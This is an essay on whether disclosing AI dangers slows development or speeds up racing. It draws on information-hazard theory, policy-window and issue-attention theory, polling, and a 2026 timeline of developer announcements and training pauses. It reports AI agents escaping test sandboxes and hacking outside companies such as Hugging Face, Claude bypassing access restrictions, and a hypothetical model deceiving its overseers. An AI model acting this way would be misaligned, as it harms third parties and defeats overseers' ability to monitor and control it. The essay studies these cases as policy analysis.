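# Whether public disclosure of AI danger produces restraint or accelerates racing

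## What is disclosed, to whom, and what counts as restraint or racing

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence sometimes learn that one of their systems is dangerous. Sometimes the public learns it too, because an employee leaks a document, a whistleblower comes forward or the company publishes the finding. Such news can slow development, because the company may become more cautious, voters may demand laws and investors may pull out. It can also speed development up, because competitors and foreign governments learn from it how far the technology has come.

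The question comes from AI takeover scenarios, in which people lose control to AI systems and a leak forces someone to decide whether to continue. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo about a model that seems to be working against its developer. The company and the US government must then choose between shelving the model and protecting a two-month lead over a Chinese competitor.

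### One memo, three kinds of information

Suppose an AI company's safety staff write an internal memo about its newest model, which only employees can use, and someone leaks the memo to a newspaper. The staff report that they have caught the model giving them false accounts of its own work, and that it now does a year's worth of research in a month. They end by explaining that the training team achieved this speed by having thousands of copies work on long simulated research projects and rewarding those whose results held up.

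The deception is danger information, meaning news that a system is unsafe. Specialists would treat it as evidence of misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims other than the ones its developer tried to give it. Developers find many other faults by testing and questioning a model, but a deceptive model can pass those checks. The research speed is capability information, meaning news of what a system can do and how far ahead its developer is. The training recipe is method information, which lets others copy the system.

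An editor cannot easily report the deception in the memo without also revealing what the model can do. A legislator who reads only that some model deceives its overseers cannot tell whether to call a hearing, since deception by a clumsy customer-service chatbot is just a nuisance. The memo is alarming because the deceptive model does a year's research in a month, so anyone who wants to convey the danger has to convey some of the capability. Readers can also infer capability from a safety finding. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) pointed out that results on dangerous capabilities tend to track a model's general ability. A competitor who reads such a finding may therefore discover that it is falling behind and cut safety to catch up.

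In autumn 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore lacked much of the evidence they needed to check the conclusions.

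### Who races, and why

A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models. Under California's law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold may already miss some of the most capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models stayed within that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. A company that has trained one larger model still counts as a frontier developer, but many of the law's duties apply only to models above the threshold.

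Competition is the usual explanation for why a developer does not slow down after finding something alarming. In a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international mechanism for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up, and it is weaker than a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories wanted this mechanism because they thought no single lab could slow down under "intense competitive pressure". American policymakers similarly fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead.

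*Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates the trap with numbers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) If one party races while the other holds back, the racer gets 4 units of benefit and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. On these payoffs, a party that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. The paper leaves open whether that party should race.

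The same work contains a simple model of how racing reduces safety. An actor has a safety range, the highest level of capability it knows how to develop or deploy safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. The actor is safe while the range stays above the frontier. When the frontier is about to overtake the range, the actor has to be able to stop, and competition makes stopping harder. Competition also slows the growth of the range relative to the frontier. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as much time before each new level is reached. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race also draws money and staff away from safety research.

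### Channels and audiences

How the memo gets out determines who reads it and how much of it they see. In a leak, a document gets out without the developer's consent, and any audience may see all of it, including the recipe. Leaks can be accidental, as in March 2026, when Anthropic exposed a draft announcement of its model Claude Mythos. A developer that makes its own announcement chooses the date and wording, and can leave out the recipe.

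A whistleblower can choose which documents to disclose and to whom, and may well choose an official. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Their findings suggest that a government programme for receiving such reports will work better if it pays whistleblowers, protects them, lets them stay anonymous, advises people who are still deciding whether to report, and has enough staff and money. These findings are about getting information to an authority, so they don't show what happens when the same information reaches a newspaper.

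A confidential report to a regulator is not public disclosure, though it may contain the same facts. Under SB 53, the model's deception in the invented memo would be a "critical safety incident" if it undermined the company's controls or monitoring, happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The company would then have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. That report is exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the public gets a yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, SB 53 also forbids retaliation against risk staff who take serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, a list that does not include newspapers.

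Some proposals combine the channels. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours regular public reports, with fuller private ones for regulators or trusted evaluators. It favours a regular schedule because reports tied to model releases can miss uses of a model inside the company, such as those of the model in the memo.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company withheld the affected organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It separately briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency.

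Different audiences will care about different parts of the memo. The public and legislators will probably focus on the deception. Investors could react either way, since deception suggests lawsuits and shutdowns, while a year's research in a month suggests a company about to leave its competitors behind. Rivals would most like the recipe, but they can judge from the research speed alone whether they are losing. A foreign government may see that speed as proof of a national lead and suspect that the warnings of danger are a pretext for keeping others out.

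### The counterfactual test

Restraint means that developers build or release AI more slowly or more safely than they would have without the disclosure. Racing means that they build it faster, or spend less on safety, to beat a rival. Applying either definition requires a comparison with what would have happened without the disclosure, which nobody can observe.

Suppose the company in the example planned to release its model in June, the memo leaked in April, and the release came in September. The release was three months late, but if late chip deliveries would have pushed it to August anyway, the leak produced only one month of restraint. And if engineers spent the whole summer training a successor at full speed, the leak delayed the release without slowing development.

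Laws are even harder to attribute to a disclosure. Legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September. Had a scandal broken that August, it might have changed some votes or made a clause stricter, but it could not have led legislators to introduce the bill. Government orders are also hard to attribute. The United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June 2026, eight days after one major Anthropic disclosure and about two months after another. The dates alone do not establish which disclosure, if either, prompted the order.

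The main difficulty in judging how disclosure affects rivals is that a jump in capability can increase both disclosure and racing, without either causing the other. The jump produces alarming findings, which lead to more disclosures. It also makes competitors hurry, because they see the new products, hire from the same pool of people and get similar results in their own experiments. The same problem can make disclosure appear to produce more restraint than it does. Axios described a series of disclosures between April and July 2026 as the trigger for calls for government intervention, and in the same article said that a summer of leaps in capability had ignited the momentum for a pause. Both may be true, but we can't tell from the article how many of the 1,200 employees would have signed if the leaps had happened and the companies had kept quiet about the details.

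Firmer evidence of a disclosure's effect would be a budget or release schedule from before it, or a change of plan that makes sense only because of something it revealed. Comparisons with similar firms or countries that never heard the news would also help, but they are scarce for AI.

One disclosure can also meet the tests for both restraint and racing. After the memo leaks, its developer might suspend the model while a competitor two months behind sees an opening and cancels its own safety tests. Or the developer might pause for a month and then hurry to recover the lost time. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a formal reason to expect mixed results, because competitors may compete less if they learn that they are far apart and may cut corners if they learn that they are close. Adding up the changes does not settle whether the result is restraint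 or racing, because if the leader pauses and the follower speeds up, the frontier could advance more slowly while the gap between them narrows.

Capability information does not always push towards racing either. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before further training shapes its behaviour. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on this and other measures, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic had earlier released figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development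 inside frontier labs* presented them as information the world needs while it considers slowing down. Competitors can still use any of these figures to judge who is ahead.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the standard vocabulary for worries about disclosure in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it, and he sorted these hazards partly by how the information is transmitted.

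Specific content, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, is a data hazard, as a detailed training recipe would be. An idea hazard can arise without details, because showing that something is possible can make others more likely to achieve it. The memo's line about research speed poses this risk. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Competitors may already have automated research on a list of twenty promising directions, and they can learn from the headline which one to fund. If the memo showed how the company organises its teams, rivals could copy that too, which would be a template hazard. Bostrom used the term signalling hazard for the risk that the act of communicating reveals something about the sender. When Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, it also revealed that it had a model it thought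 worth withholding.

An enemy hazard strengthens someone who may wish us ill, while a competitiveness hazard strengthens a rival who may not be hostile. The embarrassment hazard is less obvious but matters a good deal for racing. Bostrom's example is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch challenged America's claim to technological superiority. He called the Apollo project a direct response to that embarrassment. On this account, a blow to prestige can set off a race even if the loser learns nothing about how to build the technology.

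Secrecy also carries risks. An adversary who notices that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable and look harder for it. Trying to censor a book can publicize it, as the British government found with the spy memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s. Bostrom noted that the danger sometimes lies in partial information, and that the best response is then to provide more. A rival that has heard only that the AI did a year's research in a month might behave differently if it also knew about the deception.

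The typology has limits as a guide to AI disclosure. It leaves out false information, which would make up most of what an organised campaign of doubt spreads. It also lists harms without weighing them against benefits, and what counts as harm depends on who is affected. The leaked memo is an embarrassment hazard to the company but may be useful to a legislator.

Developers made most of the main disclosures of 2026 themselves, which gave them control over the timing and the omissions.

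| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March | Draft announcement of Claude Mythos | Accidental leak |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Developer's announcement |
| 4 June | Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause mechanism | Developer's announcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Developer's announcement |
| 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents | Developer's announcements |
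| 9 October | Unintended actions by Claude | Developer's announcement, with separate government briefings |
| 5 November | METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic | Outside evaluator's report, with redactions |
| 4 December | Anthropic's pretraining loss curve | Developer's announcement |

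## Restraint by the developers themselves

Disclosure could make developers more willing to slow down voluntarily. News of a dangerous system alarms people who build such systems, including those at other companies who would not otherwise have heard about it. A developer that carries on after the disclosure is also open to blame if something worse happens. Disclosure also lets competing companies see that they share a fear, so each has less reason to expect the others to exploit its caution.

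Every step of this argument can fail. Alarmed employees may have no say over a training run. A company may conclude that it was blamed because it disclosed the danger, and keep quiet next time. A company that knows its rival is frightened still doesn't know whether the rival will stop. Most of the evidence comes from what Anthropic and OpenAI did between April and December 2026.

### Withholding Claude Mythos

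When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not release the model generally because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that defenders could repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* listed the partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models.

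The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class. According to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safety restrictions, on 9 June and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described the June release as "deliberately more conservative". Project Glasswing therefore delayed and narrowed access to a finished model, but it did not require Anthropic to train the next one more slowly.

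The announcement cannot have caused Anthropic to withhold the model, because the company had decided to do so before it told the public. Its own test results prompted both the decision and the announcement. If the announcement restrained anyone, it restrained other developers, by giving them a respectable precedent for holding a model back. They also learned how far ahead Anthropic was. According to WaveSpeed's page, the model scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Anthropic's previous frontier model.

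### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

Four weeks later, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that this run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental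 runs were still on hold.

OpenAI continued work on customer products and other research during the pause, along with smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases but that he still expected a new model soon, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out early in September. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release while it added safeguards, so the public got a safer model somewhat later.

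It is unclear how much of this disclosure caused. OpenAI published the break-in within about a day of learning of it, so the dates can't show whether the company acted because it knew or because the public knew too. It may also have expected the story to come out anyway, since Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and told law enforcement. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when the two-week slowdown had begun. The company may instead have been responding to its own findings that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy under which it had promised to pause development at that level. OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported.

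The cause of the second pause is clearer. On 20 September another agent in testing gained unauthorised internet access, which showed that the August improvements had not been enough. OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the company's Micah Carroll as writing that all running of its most capable models "remains stopped". Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) put the restart at 1 October, after 11 days. If that count is right, the pause began on about the day of the incident, several days before OpenAI told the public. Outsiders had some hint of a problem in between, because the evaluator Transluce reported that week that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. But the internal discovery seems to have been enough to stop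 the work.

Publicity may have mattered more to the terms of the restart. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system again to look for other gaps. Because it had said this publicly, restarting early would have hurt the company, though it remained the judge of its own repairs. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. On 24 October, Reuters reported the restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), more than three weeks after the date Radar Digital gave for it.

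Anthropic acted similarly over the summer but told the public later. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But within two weeks, the company revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), it did so because of two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also said that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

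The two leading American developers both stopped some training that summer, but only OpenAI gave any early sign of it. According to Axios, Altman said in late July that the break-in had forced the company to pause training, and OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that it was slowing its testing. Anthropic did not disclose its own pause until about the start of September, after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. OpenAI therefore had to decide how long to wait without any public statement that its main competitor was waiting too. This weakens the part of the argument that depends on rivals seeing each other's caution.

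### Pacing the Frontier

Employees' actions after the Hugging Face disclosure are better evidence that alarm spreads between companies. On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, staff from several companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. By the end of that day it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August.

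The signatories included senior leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Even so, 267 of the first-day signatories withheld their names.

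Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of the open letter wanted Washington to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research carried out by AI systems. This was less than the headlines suggested, since they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to needing "the option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

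Anthropic's employees outnumbered OpenAI's on the list, although the incident that prompted it was OpenAI's. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June, so its employees had their own reasons to sign, but so many people at rival firms probably would not have acted together that week if OpenAI had not disclosed the break-in. An unnamed source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

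Some people in the industry credited the statement with the training pauses. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. The order of events makes this doubtful, at least for OpenAI. The company stopped its riskiest research runs immediately after the incident, about a week before the statement appeared. Its two-week training pause began in late July, which could have been before or after the statement. The statement may have done more to make a pause respectable than to cause one, since OpenAI borrowed the word "pacing" from it when announcing what it had done.

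### Amodei's call and what followed it

In early September the debate shifted from whether to have the option of slowing down to whether to use it. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger and nearly everyone else who shared his view kept their jobs, so the companies lost little of their workforce.

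Amodei then called for a slowdown himself. According to the Associated Press, he asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman had already told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement would be difficult. Some politicians wanted the companies to go ahead. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" and urged the labs to agree on a framework for pacing. (Congress took up the question separately.)

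The companies' commitments were narrower than their leaders' language. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and promised to explain how it would contribute. Under a rule OpenAI had set for individual training runs, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from its monitoring system is false. OpenAI also promised to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A company could keep all of these promises and still train very fast if its safeguards allowed it.

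By December the companies had made themselves easier to inspect. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The companies had also begun to publish measures of their own progress. But Pachocki was still proposing common limits in November, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on any.

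The developers also kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month. The interval might have been even shorter without the September appeals. Releases are also an imperfect guide to the speed of training, since a company can sell a model it finished months ago while holding back the next. Still, no visible gap in the release calendar followed Amodei's call.

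### Can one company slow down alone?

The main reason to doubt that developers will restrain themselves is competitive pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones went on. The July signatories cited the same pressure, and the US government was not offering to relieve it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America could not pause because China would not.

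Yet both companies did pause alone in the summer, Anthropic only months after giving up its promise to do so. The premise that no firm can slow down alone is therefore too strong. OpenAI's largest run was on hold for about a month, and neither company is known to have lost its place at the frontier as a result. A developer can evidently withstand a partial pause in training of a few weeks, particularly if it keeps selling its existing models and preparing the next release. We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether it could stop for six months. How long a pause can last before a rival's gains make it intolerable depends partly on the size of the lead, and formal models of races treat that question more precisely.

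Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Predictability matters to rivals as well as to the public. A company can plan to stop whenever a certain test fails if it expects its competitor to do the same, but it can't plan to match a pause that it hears about a month later.

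### The charge of marketing

Sceptics think developers talk about danger because it advertises their products. There is some evidence for this. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model had reached its highest risk level for hacking, but also reported a perfect score on a hacking benchmark and promised to release the model soon. Liu's article for Yicai reported another suspicion among Chinese internet users, that labs could use a safety pause to explain away a training run that had gone badly. The users pointed out that the two would look much the same from outside.

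Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He added that critics suspected ulterior motives partly because taking the warnings at face value would be disturbing. He is probably right about his colleagues, but their sincerity doesn't establish the company's motives, because a company can profit from a warning that its engineers sincerely believe.

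A better test is what OpenAI gave up. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors, and it said that the security work had delayed frontier research. It was in a poor position to absorb delays. Liu reported that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that some investors were disappointed to see it trailing Anthropic. Holding back its largest training run would be unlikely to impress them. But when Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause in September, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by delaying training, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

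Developers' lobbying is harder to explain away. Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI said in its defence that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. But a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, and an audit law would remove that choice. Opposing such laws is therefore some evidence that a company wants to be able to speed up again.

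### Antitrust

Even companies that want to restrain themselves jointly face a legal risk, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may be illegal. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk could deter labs from cooperating on safety even when the benefit was clear. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an illegal agreement.

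A company's antitrust risk depends on the form of the pause. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause development of similar models. They all resume once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. The scheme raises little antitrust concern if each company, under public pressure, decides for itself whether to join a pause, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, requires an agreement. The risk grows as the companies' commitments become firmer.

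The law therefore most restricts agreements between companies to pause, which would do the most to reassure a nervous rival. A company that publishes its fears and pauses alone is on fairly safe legal ground, and this is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer. The September suit cast some doubt on even that, because the subscribers based their case on public statements. A waiver of the kind Amodei requested would help. So would a government rule requiring every company to pause at the same threshold, because the companies would then not need an agreement with each other.

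### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Scientists have collectively paused research before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium, but he shelved the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the key technique, so the people asking for the pause were giving up work they were best placed to do.

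The full moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Berg later wrote that all scientists had observed the moratorium, despite much grumbling.

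Several things made the moratorium easy to keep. The letter covered only specific experiments in molecular biology, and scientists knew that a conference would soon review the ban. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money that a funding agency could withdraw. The commercial stakes were also small, although Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to commercialize the technique, did not exist until 1976.

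OpenAI's pauses shared some of these features. They covered specific kinds of training, and the company named conditions for restarting. There are also few frontier developers, and their senior scientists signed a common statement much as Berg's group did. But they work for companies that were heading for stock-market listings worth a trillion dollars or more, and no funding agency can cut off a lab that does not comply. Berg's moratorium did not reach everyone either. At about that time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to raise such concerns as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

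## Public alarm and legislation

Berg's moratorium depended on scientists who were willing to stop, but a law can also bind those who are unwilling. Because it binds every company in the country, none has to fear that a domestic competitor will exploit its caution. For a disclosure to produce restraint this way, it has to alarm the public, the alarm has to reach legislators, and they have to pass a law that slows development or makes it safer. Political scientists have studied these steps since the 1970s, often through oil spills, earthquakes and pollution, which cause damage that is easy to photograph, unlike most misbehavior by AI models.

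### Focusing events

In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the usual definition of a focusing event. It is a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industry can't settle on a reassuring account first.

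Such an event doesn't change policy by itself. Groups that already wanted change cite it as proof that the existing rules have failed, the press covers them more than usual, and legislators call hearings. Birkland found that the presence of such groups varies a good deal by type of disaster. A community of scientists and engineers used each American earthquake to argue for reducing future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and Congress talked mostly about relief. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups could point to television pictures of oil-soaked birds. Congress, which had years of failed oil-spill bills to draw on, passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

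An AI company's report that its agents escaped from a test is sudden and suggests worse harm to come. But it offers little to film, and few voters belong to the group that was harmed. Birkland's theory therefore predicts that the news will mostly energise people who already worry about AI, and that everyone else will need someone to explain why it matters. A developer that announces the escape itself also gets to give its version first.

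### Policy windows

John Kingdon's theory, published in 1984, explains why a problem that everyone recognises can still lead to no change in policy. The Option Space, a newsletter that has applied the theory to AI, describes three conditions that have to hold at the same time. An event or statistic must make the problem undeniable, experts must already have worked out a feasible solution, and the politics must be favourable, which can happen when the public mood shifts, new leaders take office or interest groups line up in support. Kingdon called these the problem, policy and politics streams. When they meet, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates whom he called policy entrepreneurs try to get their proposals adopted.

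According to The Option Space, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 created an opportunity for government action. Legislators amended the EU's AI Act and several governments founded AI safety institutes, but the international summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration.

A revelation about AI supplies only the problem. If Kingdon is right, a bill drafted a year earlier has a better chance of passing than one that staff start writing the week after the revelation, and neither will pass while the people who control the agenda oppose it. A leak just before a long recess should also achieve less than one just after an election, since elections can change the politics on their own.

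### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In a 1972 essay about the environment, he argued that public interest in a problem usually passes through five stages:

1. The problem exists and may already be serious, but only experts and interest groups pay attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
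3. They find out what a solution would cost, including the benefits that some of them would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and some other issue reaches its second stage.
5. The problem stays in the background with occasional revivals of interest. Agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiasm often survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this path if most people did not suffer from it directly, it came from arrangements that benefited many people, and it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. An AI escape without victims fits the first two conditions well but the third less well, because stories about rogue machines have held audiences for a century. He would predict a surge of alarm after a disclosure, then worry that restraint would mean falling behind China or losing useful products, and then a decline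 in public interest. On his account, the disclosure could still have a lasting effect if legislators created an agency before people lost interest.

### What Americans told pollsters

Most of the relevant polls come from September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico on 13–15 September. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain and 46% who called the risk large or moderate. Only 7% saw no risk. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) likewise reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

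In the same poll, respondents said by 43% to 37% that they would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer. They also favoured pausing work on more advanced systems over continuing it, by 48% to 31%. Those margins are much narrower than the majority that saw a danger, as Downs would expect once people learn what they would have to give up.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of respondents to a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards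 for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

How much the disclosures changed public opinion is less clear. In May 2023, long before the disclosures, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. That July, in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. The September 2026 polls found more people worried about the danger (73% and 78%), but no more who wanted AI to slow down (64% called its development too fast, and 48% favoured a pause). These comparisons are rough because the questions and samples differ, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) points to some increase in anxiety. But most Americans were already uneasy three years earlier, so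 the summer's incidents could not have created that majority, though they may have enlarged it or made its members care more.

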